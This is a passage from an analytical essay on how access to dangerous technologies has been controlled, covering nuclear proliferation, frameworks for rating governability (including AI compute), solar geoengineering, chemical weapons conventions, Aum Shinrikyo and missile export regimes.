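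Some arrangements for reducing these stocks have recently lapsed. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and made the plutonium available to industry instead. Russia formally left a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States that October. Commercial use would probably mean transporting more plutonium, and radioactive material is most vulnerable to theft in transit. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, and the share during authorised transport rose to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. However, most of the stolen material was not weapons material, and plutonium shipments have much heavier protection than industrial radiation sources.

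Intelligence services detect some of what inspectors miss. In 2009, for example, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Inspectors could then ask to see it. Governments back up all these layers with sanctions and, in a few cases, military attack.

### Nine states instead of twenty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they had a combined 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

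The comparison somewhat overstates how well the controls worked. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert with a ban on nuclear tests, so he had little reason to pick a low number. Four states had tested a bomb when he spoke, and the number with nuclear weapons has more than doubled since. But it has also gone down at times. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

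No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, and the trafficking record is also fairly reassuring. *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Physics Today, 2026) reports that states told the IAEA of 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, 359 of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 per cent of all the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material were of a few grams. A few were of kilograms, the latest in 1994. The IAEA (2025) recorded 147 incidents in 2024, only three of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

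Most of the traffickers seem to have been opportunists seeking money, with little planning or technical skill, and some of them sold material that was not radioactive at all. These figures cover only cases that someone detected and reported, and the agency says it does not know how many sales succeeded. A competent smuggler with a serious buyer would be the least likely to appear in the database, and the agency has noticed a few better-organised cases in the past decade.

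The absence of a terrorist bomb is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If the chance of a private group getting a bomb had been 3.7 per cent every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of 80 years without a case. The record is long enough to rule out a very high yearly risk, but too short to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. The difficulty of getting the material is a better reason to think the risk is low.

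### How states got through

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Critics whom Trager cites argue that sharing civil nuclear technology has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. The dispute is partly about whether those states would have found the technology elsewhere. The guarding of stocks may also have failed, since Israel may have illicitly obtained about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965, according to the appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

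A state can build up civil nuclear plants and expertise as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then leave. The treaty lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Pakistan's programme led to the most serious failure of export control. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. Khan's supplier network later began to sell as well as buy, and its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network ordered parts from companies in several countries and shipped many of them through Dubai, so a licensing official who saw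 one order could easily miss its purpose. In October 2003, American and allied authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December and handed over weapon design documents it had bought from the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

The network sold the means of making fissile material, but each customer still had to make it, so the bottleneck remained. Libya spent years and a lot of money on centrifuges and never had a working plant. Iran and North Korea had better engineers and built plants that worked. So the network greatly helped states that were already fairly capable, but did much less for Libya. As far as anyone knows, it never sold to a terrorist group, which would have been even less able to use centrifuges than Libya was.

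Iran is now the hardest test of the inspection system. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The agency has not been able to verify the stockpile since that June, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They attacked again in early 2026. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026) includes a Reuters report that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed just over 200 kilograms was underground at Isfahan, enough for around five warheads after further enrichment. It also includes a Bloomberg report that President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize the uranium.

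Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Bushehr power plant was still the only Iranian facility inspectors had visited since the June 2025 strikes, and that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the United States was threatening to attack. Iran said it intended to return to full safeguards when conditions allowed. However, some of its lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by PressTV, the state broadcaster.

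The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. But they also ended the accounting of its existing material, so outsiders now know less about it, and other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect them from attack. The dispute over Iran has spread to the treaty as a whole. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third time in a row, largely because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. The treaty's obligations still apply, and the parties expressed general support for it throughout the review.

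### Physics, treaties, alliances and luck

Physics limited access to nuclear weapons to different degrees for private groups and for states. For private groups, it was the main barrier. A cult cannot secretly build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and the cost would stop it with or without a treaty. It could realistically get the material only by stealing it or receiving it from a government. Guards help prevent theft, and fear of retaliation probably helps deter governments from supplying the material.

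Physical difficulty explains much less about why states don't have nuclear weapons. Six of the 14 states on the list of significant enrichment plants have none: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan also owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 8.6 tonnes of it held in Japan. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, built a bomb under heavy sanctions. Germany or Japan could presumably build one much faster, so something other than difficulty must be holding them back.

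Alliances are a large part of why several of these states have no nuclear weapons. Trager points out that security guarantees have eased the fears of states that go without them. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are under American nuclear protection, and the United States used its position as protector to press South Korea and Taiwan to end weapons programmes. Other states sought nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Pakistan wanted a bomb because India had one, and North Korea because it feared the United States. Security guarantees also depend on allies believing them, so doubts about American protection could increase the number of nuclear states without any change in technology.

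The treaty's own contribution is hard to judge because states that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, which makes the members' record look better than it would if everyone had joined. Still, the treaty probably influenced some states' decisions, because a government that can see that its neighbour's uranium is all accounted for has less reason to start a programme of its own. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes and no guarantee like Japan's, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, and neither built a bomb.

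The treaty and the physical bottleneck also depend on each other to limit access. Inspectors would have too much to count if there were no bottleneck, and states could have sold fissile material to others without the treaty and the export lists. It is plausible that physics made control possible and was nearly enough to stop private groups, and that politics was the main reason the number of nuclear-armed states stayed at nine.

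Control of nuclear weapons has depended partly on luck. Bostrom's remark that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard" is about the physics, but there was luck in the politics too. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states had enormous stocks of fissile material and little money to pay the guards, and the last kilogram-sized seizure dates from those years. Police caught those sellers, but nobody can be sure that they caught all of them, or how differently things would have gone if a well-funded group had been looking for a seller at the time.

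## Which properties make access to a technology controllable?

Fissile material is an unusually good point at which to control access, and few other technologies depend on anything like it. But controls can also apply to equipment, written instructions, skills, services that do the work for customers, or the infrastructure the work requires. A user usually needs several of these together, so one strong control can be enough even if the others are weak. For example, the physicists at Livermore designed a bomb from public sources, but that gave them no plutonium.

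### Where a gate can stand

Physical security and accounting can control access to a material if it is scarce, measurable, and does not change in quantity on its own. Uranium meets all three conditions, but microbes do not. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, explains that a small seed stock can grow into a large one, and that most biological agents also occur in nature. Even good controls on a material can fail because of theft, insiders, or an uncontrolled substitute.

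Machines are relatively easy to count, and they need spare parts and repairs, which gives the supplier some leverage over the buyer after the sale. Governments control machines mainly through export licences. Buyers can evade these controls by lying about their purpose, buying second-hand, or splitting an order among several companies, as Khan's network did. A product for another market can also become good enough to replace the controlled one. The American controls on AI chips in 2022 and 2023 exempted consumer hardware such as gaming chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that these chips are becoming powerful enough to undermine the controls.

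Written knowledge is much harder to control. A government can classify research and a company can keep it secret, but only until somebody publishes or steals it. After that, people can copy it almost for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Secrecy and intellectual property laws slow the copying, but they work poorly across borders and mostly restrain people who obey the law. In the 1970s, for instance, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

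A leak of information can also enable far more people to use a technology than a leak of material. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium adds only a few people to *N*, the number able to use the technology, because the thief has only that kilogram to use or share. Someone who steals a file can copy it for the whole world, which can add everyone who already has the other inputs.

The need for tacit knowledge limits access to a technology even when nobody guards that knowledge, because it spreads only as fast as skilled people can train others, usually by working beside them. Libya probably gained so little from Khan's network partly because it lacked this knowledge. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris similarly argues that biological weapons are much harder to produce and spread effectively than most people believe.

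Governments can strengthen the barrier that scarce skill creates by influencing where skilled people work and whom they teach. For example, they can refuse visas. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to move former weapons scientists into peaceful research. But free societies can't control much of this without violating privacy and freedom of association. Skill is also hard to measure, so officials can't audit it as they audit uranium. The barrier fails when an expert emigrates, takes a bribe or wants to carry out an attack. It also weakens when a machine or kit can do a step that used to require practice, and people may not notice this until someone with little training has succeeded.

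A service lets people use a technology without possessing it. Most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, and many laboratories order DNA instead of making it. The provider can check who its customers are and cut them off halfway through a job, which a seller can't do after selling a machine. People can get around these controls with false identities or stolen accounts, or by using resellers or providers that don't check their customers. The controls also work only while the service is much cheaper or better than what customers could do themselves.

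Finally, some activities need power stations, airfields or very large buildings, which are hard to hide and already regulated by governments. A supercomputer with 20,000 advanced AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Its owner could still put it underground or inside a factory, or split the work among many smaller sites. Outsiders who find the building also cannot tell what its computers are doing unless the owner monitors and reports it.

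### Four schemes

*Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), edited by the chemical and biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, rates 14 emerging technologies as high, medium or low on two sets of properties. Michael Moodie describes the method in *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review published by the Arms Control Association. The risk of misuse depended on how accessible the technology was, how easy it was to misuse, and how much harm misuse could cause and how soon. Governability depended on how mature the technology was, how many scientific disciplines it combined, whether it was mainly hardware or intangible information, how fast it was advancing and how far it had spread internationally.

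Only one technology rated high on both risk and governability: chemical microprocessing devices, miniature systems for making chemicals under very precise control. Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak therefore made it the top priority for regulation. This is a sensible use of regulators' time, but the ranking is a poor guide to how worried to be, because on the access reading a high-risk technology is grey if it is highly governable and closer to black if it is not. Moodie also points out that the ratings were subjective, so an equally expert group might have set different priorities.

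In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied why states agree to limit some weapons but not others. They rated technologies on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civil use, and "integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. If the two uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the agreement, so states refuse to let them in. A technology with both problems is in what they call a "dead zone". They sorted 24 technologies into 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

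| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use easy to tell from civil use | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, such as warships. Agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to tell from civil use | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Agreements possible with intrusive inspection | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

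Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from long-range rockets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, largely because space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the United States wanted. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets still stood on open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Relations between them had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe note that talks on anti-satellite weapons were failing by 1979, the year the same governments signed a second missile agreement.

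The evidence from the dead zone is less convincing. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because states cannot verify it. If a missing treaty and a weak one both count as support, it is unclear what evidence would refute the theory.

In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, the physicist Christopher Chyba (2020) considers a narrower question than misuse in general, whether a new technology makes nuclear war between the major powers more likely. He sets out three axes: how fast the technology advances and spreads, what it does to deterrence and defence, and how it affects decisions in a crisis. Control of access depends mostly on the first. Under that heading, Chyba considers whether a technology is a weapon or an "enabling technology" with many uses, and whether its cost,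 complexity, tacit knowledge and commercial value suggest fast or slow spread. He also considers whether the technology is advancing faster than treaties can be negotiated, and whether rivals could see important advances. For example, other countries can watch the tests that a missile defence system needs, but a government could develop a cyber weapon in secret until the day it used it.

Sastry and colleagues asked which input to AI a government could most easily control. They compared inputs on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its owner can exclude others from it, whether it can be measured, and whether it comes from only a few suppliers. They also rated the trained model, the output, on the same properties.

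| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Only the computing power column has high ratings throughout. A chip can do only so much work at a time, so one person's use of it excludes another's, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. One company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only one other company builds. The ratings support controlling AI during training more than afterwards, because running a copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

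### Where the schemes agree and conflict

In all the schemes, physical things are easier to control than information, wide commercial use makes control harder, and controls work better on activities that outsiders can observe. Harris's ranking fits these points, with nuclear technology the most governable, biotechnology next and information technology last. Cyber weapons rank as the hardest to control because they need no special materials or facilities, and anyone with a computer can in principle make one.

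Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Sastry and colleagues about computer chips. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves, but they expected most of the technologies they excluded to be indistinguishable and highly integrated. That would put chips in the dead zone for arms control, whereas Sastry and colleagues rate computing power as controllable in every respect. Both can be right because they consider different kinds of control. An arms control treaty requires the states it limits to consent and admit inspectors, whereas an export control requires only the suppliers' cooperation, so a few governments can keep chips from a country without its consent.

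How controllable a technology appears also depends on how broadly it is defined. Vaynman and Volpe treat all biotechnology since 1953 as one case and find control nearly hopeless. Tucker's contributors rated individual techniques and found some fairly governable. A broad category can hide a bottleneck, so rating a particular way of causing harm is usually better than rating a whole field.

In Chyba's view, the rapid spread of a technology may also calm relations between great powers, because no country expects to gain a lasting advantage by moving first. But rapid spread is almost always bad for control of access, since more people can misuse the technology. A scheme that measures stability between states is therefore a poor guide to misuse by small groups, even where it covers the same properties.

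### Six tests

The list below combines questions from all four schemes. The selection is new here and appears in none of them.

1. Scarce input. Does every user need something that is hard to get and hard to replace?
2. Few suppliers. Do so few companies or states provide it that they could agree whom to refuse?
3. Visible activity. Would outsiders notice someone using the technology, or preparing to, in time to act?
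4. Separable civil use. Can officials stop the harmful use without stopping the useful one?
5. Hard to copy. After one person has gained the capability, does the next person still face most of the original difficulty?
6. Slow spread. Will the answers stay the same for long enough to set up a gate and run it?

Nuclear weapons pass most of these tests, while cyber weapons fail nearly all of them. Nuclear weapons do least well on the fourth, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. States have dealt with that through inspection.

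Counting the tests a technology passes is a poor way to judge how controllable it is, because some tests matter more than others. The first two together show whether there is a bottleneck, and without one the others help much less. Failing the fifth can cancel the benefit of passing the rest, since a single leak then gives everyone access. Many technologies also have mixed results. Trager observes that the software for autonomous weapons spreads easily by copying, but that building the hardware for large swarms may take the resources of a large actor. Controlling access to the hardware could therefore limit swarms while doing little to stop a single home-made drone.

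The tests also leave out harm per use, so a doomsday agent could pass all six and still be black.

### Solar geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing reflective particles at an altitude of around 20 kilometres. Volcanoes have also cooled the Earth this way. Mount Pinatubo released about 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by perhaps half a degree Celsius for a few years, according to the climate researcher Alistair Duffey in *Geoengineering Solution Embraces Aircraft to Cool Earth Temps*, an article from the American engineering society ASME.

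The method could offset some global warming, but countries want different amounts of cooling and would suffer different side effects. The cooling would also have to continue for decades. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) notes that if it stopped abruptly, the warming it had offset would return within one to three years.

Stratospheric aerosol injection is also cheap. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) estimates that a limited programme to halve the rate of warming would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) compares this with an estimate of $4 trillion a year for bringing the world's net emissions to zero. Smith and Wagner observe that the problem is getting states to hold back, whereas most climate policy has to persuade them to do more.

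**Scarce input.** Sulphur is a common industrial by-product, so the scarce input is the aircraft. Most planes cannot fly safely at 20 kilometres. Smith and Wagner assumed a new high-altitude tanker and judged that developing one would be neither technologically difficult nor prohibitively expensive. Costs before the first flight would be about $3.5 billion. A programme large enough to halt warming would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* by SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight. Figures in *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), an engineering paper, imply a similar cost. Offsetting roughly two-thirds of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide would take about 10 million tonnes of particles a year, at a target cost of no more than a few dollars per kilogram.

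This bottleneck may be easing. Smith said in 2018, in Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs*, that modified existing planes could not do the job. But Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* reports that Duffey and his colleagues have since simulated injection at lower altitudes and found that it could still be effective. They considered a converted Boeing 777 freighter that would carry 110 tonnes on each of 5.7 flights a day. About 45 of these could lift as much sulphur dioxide in a year as Pinatubo released. The two findings are compatible because particles fall out faster at lower altitudes, so the cheaper planes would need more material for the same cooling.

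Access is easier to control when a technology has few suppliers. Only a few companies build jets of this size, and they could refuse a suspicious customer. But many such jets are already in service, and a government could convert some from its national airline. Controlling supply would probably stop a private group but only delay a state.

The technology passes the test of visible activity most clearly. Smith and Wagner's programme would need about 4,000 flights in its first year, increasing by 4,000 each year to about 160 a day by the fifteenth. The flights would use airliner-sized planes from bases in several countries, and Smith and Wagner doubt that anyone could keep them secret. Delivering 10 million tonnes a year in 20-tonne loads would take about 1,400 flights a day.

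Other states could also measure the layer itself with their own instruments. Working out who had contributed what would be harder, because winds would mix particles from different sources within weeks. Yahav and colleagues suggest putting an identifying signature in each batch of particles. Three of the four work for Stardust, which is developing such particles, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, though they call deployment premature. Tagging would help participants check one another, but a state acting alone could use plain sulphur. The missing tag would show that the material was unauthorised but not whose it was, so investigators would again have to watch airfields to find the source.

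**Separable civil use.** Thousands of flights releasing sulphur in the stratosphere would not look like ordinary aviation, so they would be highly distinguishable in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. But the beneficial and harmful uses may be physically identical. The same flights could be part of a joint programme that most countries had approved, or they could carry out one country's decision to set the temperature for everyone. Officials would have to judge who had authorised the flights, which they could not measure with any instrument.

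Stratospheric aerosol injection is hard to copy because it requires a fleet of aircraft, even though the methods are in published papers and can't be kept secret. The particles fall out after a year or so, so the fleet has to fly every year to maintain the cooling. A few months of secret flights would achieve very little.

**Slow spread.** A new aircraft fleet would take years to build, which gives other countries time to object. Using existing jets would shorten that period, and so might an uncrewed aircraft now being designed. SRM360 reports that it would need no pressurised cabin, saving weight and money. Dozens of governments could already afford the smaller programme.

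For private groups, then, the technology is a grey ball, and access controls are fairly reliable, since these groups would need large aircraft, airfields and years without interference. Supply controls would hardly limit states. States might still be restrained because everybody would see what they were doing and could respond with diplomacy, sanctions or force. This might be enough, since there are few possible actors and the harm builds up slowly, but it depends much more on politics than on access.

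### Rating a technology before anyone knows its uses

Aerosol injection is easy to rate because people proposed it for a specific purpose. People find uses for many other inventions only later. Tucker conceded that misuse is hardest to predict early in a technology's development. Moodie, in the Arms Control Association review, objects that this is also when regulation could do the most good.

Chyba's example of the aircraft carrier shows how ratings can go wrong. The British navy introduced carriers in 1917 but long regarded them as scouts for its battleships, while Japan and the United States recognised that carriers could change the nature of sea power. Experts rating the carrier in 1917 could have understood how the ship worked and still missed its main use.

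This objection weakens the six tests to different degrees. Whether few companies make a machine and whether people can copy it depend on the technology as it is now, but nobody can say which input is scarce, or whether the civil use is separable, without some idea of the harmful use. Waiting for certainty is also risky because, as Trager argues, it may be much harder to destroy capabilities that have already spread than to prevent the spread. In the meantime, controls that are cheap and easy to remove, such as a register of large purchases, are probably better than bans.

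The opposite mistake is to treat every new technology as a danger. A workshop at the US National Defense University concluded that people often confuse emerging technologies with emerging threats. Its report, *How Emerging Technologies Become Emerging Threats* (Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, 2023), draws attention to social, cultural, political and economic influences as well as technical ones. Tucker's book supports this with a case study by Caitriona McLeish and Brian Balmer, who found that it took a network of people in government and industry to turn the insecticide Amiton into a British nerve agent.

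Tucker nevertheless assumes that some people will have malign intent, because there is too little evidence about motives to rate them. In the earlier arithmetic, this means assuming that *p*, the share of people who would attack, is above zero without estimating it. Moodie thinks this oversimplifies the problem, and he is right that intent belongs in an assessment of risk. Intent matters less for the six tests, which are about whether access controls would work against someone who wanted to misuse the technology.

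These tests cannot show that access to a technology needs to be controlled. Motor vehicles are in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone and would fail most of the tests, because many companies make them, nearly everyone has a good reason to want one, and an attacker's lorry looks like any other until the attack. People have used vehicles to kill, but one driver can do only limited harm, and societies let almost any adult who passes a driving test have a vehicle.

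## How well has control worked for chemicals, missiles, encryption and drones?

Governments have tried to control access to all four technologies, mostly with export licences. None has caused harm anywhere near Bostrom's threshold of devastation, so their colours depend on how much harm below that threshold governments would tolerate.

### How an export-control regime works

In an export-control regime, a group of supplier states agrees on a list of goods, software and know-how to control. The list often includes performance figures so that licensing officers can tell a listed item from a similar but harmless one. Besides the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main groups are the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology. None of these is a treaty. Each government writes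 the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the licensing process. A company whose product is on the list applies for a licence, which ties the item to the buyer and use the company declared. Passing the item on to anyone else requires new permission, and the government can audit the company afterwards. In the United States, an unauthorised export can bring a fine of up to $300,000 per violation and, if wilful, up to 20 years in prison.

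Control has weaknesses besides buyers who lie. The list may lag behind the technology, and a supplier outside the group may sell what the members refuse. An audit is also of little use if the customer can copy the item.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry needs many of the substances that go into chemical weapons, so governments cannot simply ban these substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the weapons and sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules by how much peaceful use they have.

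| | Peaceful use | Example | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin | At most one tonne per state; no trade with states outside the treaty |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Amiton, the insecticide that became a British nerve agent | Declarations and inspections; no trade with states outside the treaty |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics | Declarations from plants making over 30 tonnes a year, which inspectors may visit |

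The convention also forbids using any other toxic chemical as a weapon. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because water treatment and much of industry depend on it, but a chlorine attack still violates the convention.

Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) declare each year what their plants have done and what they expect to do (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), OPCW inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries by August 2025. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, though none ever has. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block such an inspection.

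The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked very well for declared weapons. Its members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared, with the United States finishing last in July 2023, and have destroyed or converted all 97 declared production plants. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, soon after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, by some estimates more than 1,400. It gave up over 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and by January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. But the declaration was false, and the Assad government amended it 20 times under questioning. When the government fell in December 2024, 19 of the inspectors' 26 points of concern were still open.

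The new government let the inspectors in. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that they found a hidden cache, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August 2026 the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had suspected for over a decade that Syria was hiding weapons, but they could not find them until the government that hid them was gone.

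Since 2014, OPCW investigators have identified 20 likely or confirmed chemical attacks in Syria, 14 with chlorine, three with sarin and three with sulphur mustard. The deadliest chlorine attack that they have attributed to a perpetrator killed 43 people in 2018, when a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders on a residential area of Duma.

Other members besides Syria are under suspicion. In 2025 the organisation's head expressed great concern about a growing number of alleged attacks worldwide (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it in combat. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation found that Russian troops had used it against Ukrainian soldiers (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Russia's envoy replied that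 the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Industrial inspections could hardly have prevented such use, since police forces everywhere stock tear gas.

Nerve agents are therefore a grey ball. Nobody would tolerate general access to them, and hardly anyone outside a few states has had them. Chlorine is closer to a white ball, because societies accept nearly open access to it and the occasional attack.

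### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a private group could get without the controls of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect two years after the sect's attack on the Tokyo subway. The sect had a lot of money, its own laboratories, trained scientists and the legal protections of a registered religion. It bought chemicals through front companies, and no supplier or official stopped it.

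Aum Shinrikyo first tried biological weapons. From 1990 its members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

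The sect Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the most detailed study of the sect's weapons, draws on insiders' accounts. At the launch of the first edition, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In other words, the biological work needed more tacit knowledge.

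In June 1994 the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

This was far less than Aum had wanted. Its plant, built to make sarin by the tonne, never worked properly. By March 1995 the sect was expecting a police raid, so it made the batch for the subway attack in a hurry. The sarin was impure and the means of releasing it were crude. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the sect's programmes as complex engineering, which seems right. Aum had good chemists but no working factory, and even with both it would still have needed a good way to spread the sarin.

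The low death toll is weak evidence that access controls work, because the sect faced hardly any. Its main obstacle was a lack of skill, followed by time pressure. Visible signs of its activity did less to prevent the subway attack than they should have. A newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's compound in January 1995, nearly three months before the attack.

Islamic State later had somewhat more success with chemical weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that it fired sulphur mustard from artillery at the Syrian town of Mari' in 2015. But by then it was running cities, so it did not have to hide its workshops from the police.

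### Missiles

NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* calls the regime an informal association. Seven governments founded it in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. It covers unmanned aircraft as well as missiles. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They decide case by case on lesser systems and most components.

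The number of countries with missiles has nevertheless grown. More than 30 now have ballistic missiles, according to NTI's *Proliferation Challenges*. Cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft, spread from three countries in 1987 to 23 countries and one non-state group in 2021, according to Alberque and Wright's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021).

The number of countries with missiles has grown, but Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, argues that the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". Knox (2017) similarly concluded, from a data set of every ballistic missile that any country owned, that the regime had slowed the spread. These findings are compatible with the growing number of owners. A count of owners gives a country with a few old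 short-range rockets the same weight as one with intercontinental missiles, and it does not show how many countries would have had missiles without the regime.

The best evidence that control mattered for missiles is the Condor II, which Argentina was developing in the 1980s with Egypt and Iraq as partners. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime cut off the supply of technology, the United States pressed Argentina to stop, and Argentina gave up the missile in the early 1990s.

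Other buyers found suppliers outside the regime. China contributed heavily to Pakistan's missile programme and sent sensitive technology to Iran and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. In 2000 China promised to stop helping others build nuclear-capable missiles, and in 2004 it applied to join the regime. The members turned it down because they were still concerned about Chinese firms. North Korea sold missiles too, and Spector's article describes Iran's Khorramshahr missile as probably derived from a North Korean one.

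Space rockets are another way for missile technology to spread, since much of their technology also works in missiles. SIPRI (2022) reports that this technology has spread, and that it has become harder for members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to respond since Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries are members, and every decision needs consensus. However, an analyst quoted in Arms Control Today's *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* thought it debatable whether the spread was speeding up.

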